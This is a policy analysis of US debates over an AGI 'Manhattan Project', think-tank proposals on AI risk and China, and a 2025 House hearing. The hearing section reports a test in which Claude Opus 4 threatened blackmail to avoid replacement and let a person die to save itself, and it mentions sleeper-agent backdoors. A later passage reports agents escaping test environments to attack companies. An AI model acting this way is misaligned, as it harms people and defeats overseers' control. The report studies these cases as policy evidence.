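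Almost no evidence could count against Kuiken's argument. If the absence of a visible Chinese program is itself a reason to hurry, then the United States should hurry whatever China does. Acting early as a precaution also makes sense only if a race is not itself dangerous. When Axios asked about the fear that humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but said, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He did not address in that answer whether any government would be in control of AGI.

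Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, answered the question on regulation. He thought the Trump administration was not "completely allergic to regulations" and said he would worry more if the country were complacent while China surged ahead. Neither man treated safety as a way to help the United States win.

Later testimony has mostly supported Lovely's view of the Chinese government. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and were pursuing AI at every level from chips to applications. At the same hearing, Mahmood (2026), of the conservative America First Policy Institute, took a harsher view of Beijing but called it a "fast-following adversary" whose ambitions exceeded its abilities. But DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has said openly that it wants to build AGI, so Helberg's claim would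 have been better supported if it had been about companies.

The commission's own researchers have also moved on to a different worry. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but concentrates on Chinese factories. Open models take less computing power to deploy, and factories that use them generate data that no rival has. The researchers warned that China could build an advantage this way even if American chip controls succeeded. If they are right, reaching AGI first would not settle the competition they described.

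It's easy to see how people in Washington confused the two kinds of race. Lin (2026) observes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject. A member of Congress who has heard about that deadline many times could easily assume it is a deadline for AGI.

### Safety advocates were mostly alarmed

Most people who worried about AI catastrophe and commented publicly on the proposal saw it as the start of an arms race. Many of them believed that China had not yet decided to race to AGI, and that an American crash program might push it to do so. Some noted that the commissioners had chosen as their model the Manhattan Project, which built a weapon in secret. They could have chosen Apollo, which was also a huge government effort to beat a rival but put people on the moon in public view.

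Lovely drew a comparison with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American officials and politicians had warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, and the claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. The parallel isn't perfect, because DeepSeek soon showed that China was close behind in AI, so it works better as a warning about acting on an unproven claim.

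The best objection from the Manhattan Project's history is that its secrets were stolen. Spies inside the program helped the Soviet Union test an atomic bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States. One safety advocate made this point after R1 came out, adding that a standoff between two countries with AGI could be disastrous. If an AGI program had weak security, the United States might fund China's AGI as well as its own. This purely competitive reason to attach security conditions should have appealed to the commissioners. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) added that rivals might sabotage such a project before it finished.

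A smaller group was more open to a government project. Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would end up running AGI development because no startup could protect or manage such a system. In a government program, officials could require security clearances, guard the weights and hold a model back until it passed its tests. They could also use part of a lead over China for safety work, which is hard for a company with competitors a few weeks behind.

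Someone with these hopes could see the recommendation as an opportunity, since Congress would still have had to write the terms. These would not have been hard to write, because Matheny had already suggested writing protection against theft into Pentagon contracts, and the commission was proposing some of the largest AI contracts in history. But the hope depended on conditions that the commissioners had not asked for, and without them the program would have given the same companies more money while leaving them less time.

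### The words lasted longer than the program

In February 2025, Axios reported that commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials, and that Congress was busy with the budget. Axios expected that work on specific legislation would probably pick up. There is no public sign that Congress ever funded a race to AGI. The closest it came was the Pentagon's AGI planning committee, which can prepare for AGI without speeding up its development.

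The Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that grew out of the original Manhattan Project, used the phrase more readily. In April 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the global race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project" while promoting a plan to let companies build data centers on federal land. The plan would add computing power but would not commit the government to building AGI.

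President Trump went further on November 24, 2025, with an executive order that created the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He put the Energy Department in charge and ordered it to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, then use AI on problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and materials. He also required the department to meet federal standards for cybersecurity and supply chains, which was more security than the commission had asked for.

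The Genesis Mission aims to speed up science with AI, whereas the commission called for a program to build AGI. The mission could succeed completely without anyone building AGI. It also depends on Congress for funding, because an executive order cannot appropriate money.

The commission probably wasn't the source of the slogan. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024, four months before the commission's report, that Trump's allies had drafted an order for a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology. Politicians have used the comparison for decades to show that they take a technology seriously. By this report's test of causation, the case that the commission influenced the Genesis Mission is weak, because others had used the phrase first and the mission's goal differed from the commission's.

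### What the commission asked for next

The commission's AI proposals changed a great deal over the following two years.

| Report | Total recommendations | Main proposals on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 32 | A program to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts and a DX rating |
| November 2025 | 28 | Tracking of advanced chips, cloud rental in place of chip sales, and a task force on robots and other autonomous systems |
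| November 2026 | 30 | Proof that chip sales to China don't use up capacity America needs, security assessments of Chinese open-weight models, and a national data initiative |

The public text of the 2025 list does not include an AGI program. The first of its ten priorities was now a new agency to enforce export controls and sanctions, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The eighth recommendation, on advanced technology competition with China, is classified and could include the AGI program, though it would be odd to classify an idea that the commissioners had spent the previous year promoting in public.

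The 2025 proposal on chips was the most detailed of the AI measures. The USCC wanted the Commerce Department to require tracking technology in advanced chips so that officials could tell when smugglers diverted them. It also wanted to replace a "sell" model with a "rent" model, under which Chinese customers could use American chips above a certain level of performance only through the cloud. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities and report anyone they suspected of military work or espionage.

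This was partly a response to a workaround the commissioners had described a year earlier, in 2024, in which Chinese companies rented controlled chips from cloud providers abroad. A licensed rental system would at least let Washington see who was using the chips and cut off their access. But it would still help approved Chinese developers train models, so it makes most sense to someone more worried about losing control of the hardware than about the models themselves. Congress took up chip sales separately, in bills that gave American buyers priority.

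In 2025 the commissioners called for another race, this time to lead in quantum computing by 2030, under a national goal called "Quantum First." They were more candid about their evidence than in 2024, writing that they presumed China was "actively racing" to build quantum computers able to break encryption and was probably hiding its best work. A similar statement in the 2024 report would have prevented some of the argument about AGI by making clear to readers that they were reading an assumption.

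The 2025 list also had a little more about safety. In a plan for robots, drones and other autonomous systems, the commission wanted the Department of Homeland Security to look for weaknesses in Chinese-made systems used in critical infrastructure and to set mandatory cybersecurity standards. It wanted the State Department to coordinate with allies on arms control for autonomous weapons. But it also wanted the Pentagon to "rapidly prototype and deploy" autonomous systems, including in combat, and the plan included no testing requirement for them.

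Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI program in 2025, were chair and vice chair by the time the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on November 18, 2026. The report has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models, and another on how China collects and uses data. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the recommendations, the commissioners asked for three main things on AI and data.

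The commission wanted companies that export advanced AI chips to China to prove that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs, including for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. It also proposed a "US data initiative" to coordinate how the federal government manages data. People would have to opt in before companies used their personal data, and data brokers could not send sensitive data to anyone under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, even with consent.

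The third request concerned Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The commission was worried about data leaks and cyberattacks, so it recommended independent security assessments before Americans use these models for designated purposes, such as critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. Permission would be temporary, and companies would have to disclose more about where their models came from.

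Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report in which House chairmen raised the same worry about Chinese open-weight models. They found that American businesses already used these models widely, often in ways that were hard to track, because the models were cheap and nearly as good as the best. They compared the situation to Huawei, whose network equipment American carriers kept buying for years after Congress warned against it. The chairmen must have started their report long before the commission published its own, so the timing suggests a shared concern more than the commission's influence.

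With this proposal the commission accepted, for the first time in these three reports, that someone independent should examine an AI model before people rely on it for important work. It even wanted a kind of license for a model's users, though not for its developer. The requirement applies only to Chinese models, so an American model with the same flaws would not need the assessment, even if it ran the same power plant.

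## Think-tank reports and briefings: what each asked for and what officials took up

Private groups advised national-security officials about AGI both before and after the commission proposed its program. Their requests mostly became more modest. In 2024 a company under contract to the State Department wanted Congress to outlaw the largest training runs. By 2026 the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which former Trump officials founded, was asking for lab security standards, more money for government testing and emergency plans.

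### From a limit on training to plans for emergencies

The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation works on biological, chemical and nuclear threats. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, it invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to monitor AI as well. It did so after hearing from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on the technology. Gladstone won the contract, which was worth $250,000 according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Before Gladstone briefed the bureau, its founders told TIME, officials elsewhere had often agreed that the risks were serious but said that another team was responsible for them.

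The resulting report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), warned about weapons that AI could help people build and AI systems that nobody could control. It blamed competition between AI companies, which rewards spending on new abilities more than spending on safety. Its executive summary did not name China, though it warned that someone could steal American models and use them against the United States.

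Their plan drew on nearly all six elements. The government would start with interim safeguards and controls on the chip supply chain. Congress would then create an agency with the power to license AI development, and would make developers liable for harm under civil and criminal law. An international agency and a treaty regime would come last. TIME reported that the American agency would also cap the computing power used to train a model, perhaps just above what GPT-4 had needed, and that exceeding the cap would be illegal.

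Harris and colleagues proposed basing such limits on "breakout" time, the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that matched the best existing one. In their example, regulators would aim for a breakout time of 18 months for a model like GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions. This might give safety researchers more time, but the limit would affect American companies first, because they were at the frontier. The report listed possible harm to innovation and competitiveness among the difficulties of regulating AI. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the limit without some outside shock, and Congress has never enacted one.

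RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd asked for much less in February 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, took their paper to the Senate Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee that March. Its chairman was now Mike Rounds, who had spoken against a pause in 2023. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million elite programmers. He then described five problems:

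1. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon," such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back.
2. It might change the balance of power more gradually, to the benefit of whichever countries adopt it best.
3. It might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
4. It might act on its own, against its designers' intentions, and resist attempts to turn it off.
5. The race to build it might make war more likely, because governments could act on mistaken beliefs about how far ahead a rival was.

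Mitre saw companies in "hot pursuit" of AGI in several places, including China. In his spoken testimony, he wanted the government to understand the technology, experiment with military uses, and prepare for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise in which "the Chinese get ahead." He didn't ask for licensing, mandatory tests or a slowdown, so a senator who thought regulation would help China could agree to everything he asked for.

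The five problems also make the safety-as-competitiveness argument harder to apply. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk by Mitre, reports his later warning that easing one problem could make another worse. For instance, the United States may frighten China into doing something rash if it hurries to get a wonder weapon first, but it may lose the weapon if it slows down to reassure China. A measure can therefore make the country safer in one way and weaker in another, and officials would still have to choose. RAND has since run "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants act as the National Security Council's top officials and recommend a response.

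### Deterrence in place of a Manhattan Project

The most ambitious alternative to the commission's AGI program came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that a government racing to build superintelligence would probably provoke its rivals into sabotaging it. By superintelligence they meant AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Their reasoning goes like this:

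1. A country that builds superintelligence will either lose control of it or keep control of it. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Its rivals' survival is at risk in both cases.
2. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They can probably do so. Spies can recruit insiders, hackers can quietly spoil a training run or attack the cooling system, and missiles can destroy a data center.
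4. Defense is difficult. Putting a data center underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.
5. A government that understands all this will not start the race.

*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers and could delay superintelligence without a treaty.

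Step 1 depends on how likely a loss of control is, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it is very likely if AI takes over AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of progress would take one year, leaving people little time to notice mistakes. They compare this with the first atomic test, for which the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials afraid of losing an AI race, by contrast, might accept a chance of catastrophe above 10 percent.

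Hendrycks and colleagues respond directly to the commission's proposal but make it sound more extreme than it was. They describe a desert compound full of top researchers, which satellites could easily see and China could attack. The commission had asked for contracts with existing companies, which would have spread the work over many ordinary data centers. That would have made it harder for China to find the right target or to tell whether there was a race to stop.

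That points to a general problem with MAIM, which is that a government has to judge from outside how close a rival's software is to superintelligence. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, rests on a threat to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long loses to its rival, while one that acts too early has attacked a nuclear power over software that may fall well short of superintelligence. Sabotage might also delay the rival by only a few months, since the rival would still have its researchers and perhaps copies of its models.

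Mitre's fifth problem resembles an objection from RAND. He feared that a mistaken belief about a rival's progress could lead to preemptive action, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect the fear of preemptive action to keep everyone calm. They do propose ways to prevent mistakes. Governments would tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular acts, build large data centers far from cities, and allow inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site complies with the rules. But inspections require much of the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

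The paper also says that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" to build superintelligence are already under way. If the threat of sabotage were already working, it would probably have discouraged those companies or their investors. Perhaps none of them was close enough to provoke an attack, in which case the theory was still untested.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because militaries want the abilities that would trigger one, and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. They support much of the rest of the safety agenda. They want mandatory government tests of whether models could help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction. They prefer legal liability to licensing, because good safety practice changes every year and agencies lack the expertise to keep up. On chips, they want a license system that records where every advanced chip goes, and chips that can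 report their location and shut down if smuggled. They hope China will guard its own chips too, because neither country gains if terrorists get them. Washington helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse for the same reason.

### Should American labs try to keep China out?

Hendrycks and colleagues want American AI companies to have security good enough to stop terrorists and employees who might leak a model for ideological reasons. They think protecting models from China, which most versions of the theft argument assume companies should do, is unrealistic. They argue that security against China's best spies could take years and that the labs would lose many of their researchers, since Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. It could also make China more likely to attack, because China would find a project more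 frightening if it couldn't see into it.

Mahmood, director of AI policy at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), told Congress in April 2026 that about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American labs and research institutions had done their undergraduate degrees in China. Because Chinese law obliges citizens to cooperate with intelligence agencies, he saw a serious risk of espionage. He wanted the Pentagon to set minimum security standards for all large AI developers, including those that don't sell to it, and to require them to report attempted break-ins by hostile states.

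The disagreement is mainly about what a stolen model would be used for. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most that a model that can help make biological weapons will reach the public, since no one could take it back, and they think terrorists are much more likely than China to use it. Mahmood thinks a stolen model would also help China's army and its AI industry. His position fits better with the goal of staying ahead of China, so it is easier to win support for it in Congress. RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights supplied much of the technical detail for that position.

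Mahmood's proposal would put a binding duty on private companies, which is unusual for a group that campaigns against heavy regulation. The theft argument probably explains it, because a rule that protects American technology from Chinese spies doesn't look like a burden on American companies, even when it requires inspections, paperwork and money as other regulations do.

### Risk management in the administration's language

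Think tanks writing for the Trump administration had to explain why safety measures were compatible with its enthusiasm for AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense think tank, titled its 2025 paper *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, echoing Vice President Vance, who had said that too much regulation would mean "paralyzing" a promising technology. The paper describes effective risk management as a prerequisite for progress. Its main evidence is the history of nuclear power, which the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back for decades. An AI disaster, it argues, could do the same to American AI.

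CNAS wanted CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to lead the government's work on AI risk and to have enough money to do it. It also wanted officials to rehearse their response to an AI disaster, prepare policies in advance, and share incident-handling practices with other countries, including adversaries. It asked Congress to protect whistleblowers. Its boldest recommendation was for the White House to plan how to make testing and information sharing mandatory if voluntary arrangements failed. This avoids a fight over regulation now, but someone will have to decide whether voluntary arrangements have failed, and companies will have a strong incentive to deny it.

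The America First Policy Institute (AFPI)'s *America First AI Agenda* rejects both "onerous regulations" and acceleration without guardrails. It says people will not adopt AI widely until it deserves their trust, a version of the argument that safety helps the United States compete, based on reliability. AFPI wanted research on making military AI follow a commander's intent, and a worldwide ban on selling China key chipmaking equipment. The agenda also complains about "woke" chatbots and sexual content for children, which may have helped it reach conservative readers who would have ignored a report about catastrophe alone.

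In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahmood (2026) told the government to reject "safetyism" and "doomerism," but he also recommended independent testing of frontier models, protection against theft, stronger export controls, and plans for AI-enabled cyberattacks and pandemics. He also wanted tools to "potentially disable" dangerous foreign AI projects, and technical checks for adversaries to prove they were not using AI to threaten American lives. These resemble the sabotage and inspections in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but they would apply only to foreign projects, so China is unlikely to accept the checks.

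Some groups wrote about beating China without making a case for safety. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt founded, and the intelligence company Strider together produced *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025). Its chapters cover Chinese policy, data centers, the organizations behind them and military applications, and none of them is about safety. According to Antonio-Vila (2025), the two groups wanted a US national response as urgent as China's state-led campaign. The Institute for Progress, whose chip projections support export controls, has also published work on AI "sleeper agents," models that someone has secretly corrupted to misbehave later. Mahmood cited that work when he warned Congress that China might poison an American model in this way.

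The main requests compare as follows:

| Element | Gladstone, 2024 | RAND (Mitre), 2025 | *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | CNAS, 2025 | AFPI, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft protection | Security standards for labs | None | Against terrorists and insiders, not China | None | Minimum standards for all large labs |
| Export controls | Yes | None | Yes, with tracking of chips | None | Yes, including chipmaking tools |
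| Testing | As part of regulation | None | Mandatory for weapons risks | Voluntary, with a plan to mandate it | Voluntary |
| AGI planning | Warning signs and contingency plans | Yes, the main request | Rules for deterrence | Contingency plans and exercises | Crisis plans |
| Binding duties | Licensing and liability | None | Liability and tests, no licensing | Whistleblower protection | Security standards and incident reports |
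| Slowing down or cooperation | Legal limit on training; international agency | None | Delay through deterrence; inspections | Shared practices for incidents | Checks on adversaries |

Planning is the only element that appears in every column, and it suits both people who fear losing control of AGI and those who worry that a rival will build it first.

### What officials took up

The Gladstone report had the best official connection, since the State Department paid for it, but the least visible effect. Its first page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors', not the government's. The department didn't answer TIME's questions about the report or about whether the bureau had started to monitor AI. Mark Beall, a coauthor and former Pentagon official, left to start a political committee that hoped to pass AI safety legislation by the end of 2024. Congress passed nothing like the Gladstone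 plan that year.

Gladstone did better when it wrote about China. Its April 2025 report argued that Chinese spies could get into every American AI data center. Perrigo reported in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that, according to its authors, an unredacted copy had circulated in the White House. That doesn't mean anyone acted on it, but Mahmood cited the report twice in his testimony, including for the claim that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal frontier models' weights. Beall had changed his approach too. He told a House committee that America could win the commercial AI race, but that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived," and he suggested a narrow dialogue with China (Beall 2025).

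The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took up more of the agenda than its tone suggested. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, praised a section that called for evaluating frontier models because they might soon pose new national-security risks. In *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the plan's measures on AI incidents and high-security data centers, and said it had discussed the data centers "a lot" in private, without saying with whom. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* came out four months after the plan, too late to influence it, and asked the government to fund and complete the plan.

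Mahmood told Congress in April 2026 that CAISI had received only $30 million since 2023 and had 20 to 30 full-time employees, though two official documents had given it at least 21 tasks. He suggested $50 million to $100 million a year. That June President Trump signed an order on testing frontier models, and Mahmood praised it in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO* (2026) for keeping the tests voluntary. By September the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) had become more cautious about new powers. It said its AI chair wanted officials to deal with security risks "through existing authorities." Four days earlier it had published research on experimental AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had escaped their test environments and attacked at least ten other companies.

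Advocates make their most specific claims of influence about the FY2026 defense act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group that campaigns for AI safeguards, says that it:

- "directly advocated" for a framework of security requirements for the Pentagon's AI suppliers;
- helped a provision on assessing the Pentagon's AI models survive conference;
- helped shape both the House and Senate versions of the AGI planning committee.

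ARI praises two other AI provisions without claiming a role in them, which makes its list more believable. Still, advocacy groups need to show donors results, and it is almost impossible for outsiders to check whether a group helped a provision survive. The America First Policy Institute lists the same three measures among those it had focused on in 2025, but doesn't say that it wrote or saved any of them. Its list also includes fitness standards and rules on military recruiters in schools, so "focus" may mean little more than approval.

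RAND can also plausibly claim some influence on the planning committee. In March 2025, Mitre urged the Senate Armed Services subcommittee to prepare for AGI, and Congress later told the Pentagon's committee to study many of the topics he had raised, including rivals' progress and military uses. That sequence is equally consistent with ARI's account, and both could be true. It is clearer that a provision backed by both AFPI and ARI, which disagree about regulating AI companies, was well placed to pass. Elsewhere, ARI goes further than any defense act has, arguing that frontier AI is too consequential for a laissez-faire approach (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

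### The dispute over who pays

Critics have objected to the funding behind some of this work since 2023. That October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has long funded work on AI catastrophe. In December, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and that RAND had helped with President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics said the funding drew policymakers' attention away from present harms such as discrimination and toward licensing rules that might protect the leading AI companies from competition.

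Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and that its fellows answer to the offices where they work. RAND says, in a standard statement printed with its witnesses' testimony, that it discloses who funds its published research and has policies to protect its independence. These are reasonable answers to the charge that a donor dictates conclusions, but they don't fully address the worry that a donor can decide which questions get studied and which kinds of expert are available when a senator needs one.

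The funding also seems a poor guide to what RAND's experts ask for. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, wanted licensing in 2023, while Mitre asked for no regulation of developers two years later. People other than philanthropists also had an interest. When *Superintelligence Strategy* recommended that the United States adopt more military AI, one of its three authors ran a company that sold AI services to the Pentagon.

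## The House Select Committee on China: hearings on AGI and on theft

The House created its Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in 2023 to investigate competition with China. The committee can't send bills to the floor, but its members introduce bills of their own. At its June 25, 2025 hearing, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead," one witness openly argued that AI safety helps the United States compete with China, and a member asked him whether that was true. The hearing was probably the most direct test of the argument before members who specialize in China.

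The witnesses were Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic and its head of policy; Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank; and Mark Beall, the Gladstone coauthor, who had moved to the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

### What the witnesses asked for

In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark called winning the race "a necessary but not sufficient achievement," because the country also had to get safety right. He expected AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. He asked the government to keep and strengthen export controls on advanced chips, to pay for more model testing at CAISI, and to use AI faster in federal agencies, especially the intelligence agencies. Someone with no interest in safety could support the export controls and the faster use of AI in agencies.

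Beall separated the commercial race from the race to superintelligence and wanted different policies for each. To win the commercial race, he recommended "deregulation and acceleration" at home and tighter controls on China. For the race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time," he wanted a classified government program to measure the risks that people would lose control of AI systems and that someone would use them as weapons. He also asked Congress to consider how capable models should be before companies stop releasing them openly, since China can download an open model and run it on chips it already has.

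Mahnken thought Americans could fail if they "take counsel of our fears" and slow down, or if they carelessly let China keep taking their data and inventions. He wanted the government to buy more AI and guard data better. He didn't ask for model testing, though he said leaving everything to the free market would be a mistake.

### Four members raised loss of control

Fourteen members spoke at the House Select Committee on China's hearing *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), according to the transcript. Four of them, two from each party, talked about AI that people might be unable to control.

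Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, went furthest, playing a clip from *The Matrix* and saying that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it is safe." He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Nobody had a test for either requirement, so the bill could have effectively banned AGI or had almost no effect, depending on who judged compliance.

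That day, he and the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. The measure that would also bind American companies was still a draft.

Clark discussed worrying results from a test of Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Anthropic had told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. The emails it was given implied that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major lab behaved similarly when tested, but that nobody had seen this outside such extreme experiments. When Krishnamoorthi questioned him, he confirmed that a model in another Anthropic experiment had let a person die to save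 itself.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried that his computer could turn on him. Clark said no, because American companies research this risk and publish their findings, increasingly in partnership with the government. He thought severe risks could come from Chinese models, where Americans wouldn't hear about such behavior. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic's own research had shown that developers could build "sleeper agents" like this. He added that checking one model for them would take one of the company's teams about a month, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

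He had a point. Clark's reassurance depended on companies continuing to publish embarrassing results, which no federal law required, and his most vivid evidence was also about an American model. Yet within two questions the discussion had moved from what Claude did to what a Chinese model might do, and a danger that Clark attributed to every major lab had started to sound like a defect of Chinese products. Clark had made that shift easier by saying in his opening statement that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

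Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest to undoing that. She asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an advanced system, and whether the consequences would affect everyone else. She had run out of time, so she asked for written answers.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was concerned about AI systems that do their own research and development. Clark replied that you wouldn't want a system that occasionally tries to blackmail people to design its successor, so companies have to solve such problems "or else, you will lose the race." This is a clever way to explain loss of control to an audience concerned about China, because it makes uncontrolled AI another way to lose to China. Moran also asked what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall put it at the point where an AGI-level system can build its own successors. Moran agreed, then repeated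 that "we have to win this race." But the danger Beall described begins at that point no matter which country builds the system, so winning the race could mean crossing the line first.

*Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticized most of the hearing as rhetoric about democracy and winning but called some of the questions excellent. That seems fair. In May 2023 Altman was the one who brought up models approaching AGI, but by 2025 members of both parties were raising the subject themselves.

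### Does safety cost speed?

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, put the opposing argument to Clark. "It seems to me that safety and speed are conflicting values," he said, and asked how much getting safety right might hurt America's chances of winning.

Clark answered by comparing AI to cars. People buy cars partly because they have seat belts and airbags, he said, so safety technology made the market bigger, and American AI could win customers from China in the same way. He saw no tradeoff so far. But federal rules made carmakers install seat belts from 1968 and airbags by the late 1990s, so the history of car safety supports regulation at least as well as it supports leaving safety to the market.

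Johnson said he wanted to believe Clark was right, but resources were scarce. He asked Mahnken whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. "Absolutely. Absolutely," Mahnken said. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk. That was too strong, because seven months earlier the USCC had described China's extensive testing rules for chatbots, although those rules are largely about censorship.

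Clark was less categorical later. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require outside verification, even if the verifier only checked that a company met its own standards. Clark said the question showed the difficulty of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible," a tradeoff he had told Johnson he did not see. He thought it was too early to decide, because companies and the government first had to agree on tests, ideally within a year. By his own forecast, that would have left perhaps six months to make the tests compulsory before powerful AI arrived.

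When Moran asked for the most important thing the country was failing to do to win, Clark named electric power. When allowed two more answers, he added computing power and then the government's ability to set standards and check that AI is safe.

Beall gave a better reply to the worry about speed when answering someone else. He said that what matters is the two countries' relative speed. Washington can take care at home and keep its lead if it also slows China down. On this argument, safety may take some time, but export controls can make up for the delay whether or not customers prefer safer models. The controls have to work, however, and Beall had just cited an estimate that smugglers got about 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024.

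The subject also came up in discussion of a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress was then debating. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether the country could win without the moratorium. Beall said that thousands of different state bills would slow companies down, but he wanted federal guardrails along with preemption. Clark also wanted a federal framework, based on transparency and on security at AI companies. Both men used the accident version of the safety-as-competitiveness argument, and Beall cited nuclear power, as CNAS did later that year. Clark told Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, that states should stay free to make rules until Congress acted. The Senate struck the moratorium a week later.

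### Chips, power plants and talks with China

Most of the other members wanted to discuss how to win the competition with China. Moolenaar promoted his Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to report their location. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked about Chinese espionage against AI companies. Her Iowa colleague Zach Nunn called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation."

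Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the same urgency. He said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of this century, which is nearly the opposite of what Beall had told the committee. Torres asked Clark whether the Manhattan Project was the right comparison. Clark thought it was partly wrong, because private companies had created frontier AI, but he liked the idea of keeping the essential resources inside the United States. They then discussed electricity, and Torres said China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States just over 50. Neither mentioned that the first country to build superintelligence might be unable to control it.

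Beall was the only witness to propose talks with China. He told the committee that he wasn't suggesting a "Facebook friend request." The dialogue would be narrow, and it would begin only if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent and each side had a way to verify what the other was doing.

No member objected. Moulton wanted something broader, an agreement on military AI like the Geneva Conventions, because he was less worried about American conduct than about China's. He asked Mahnken which norms should be non-negotiable. Mahnken said the world was very far from any such agreement and that America should start with its allies. Moulton also insisted that the United States had to win first, since it would struggle to set rules if it was behind. This view is common in Washington, but China could reason the same way, and then neither country would be ready to negotiate until it was ahead.

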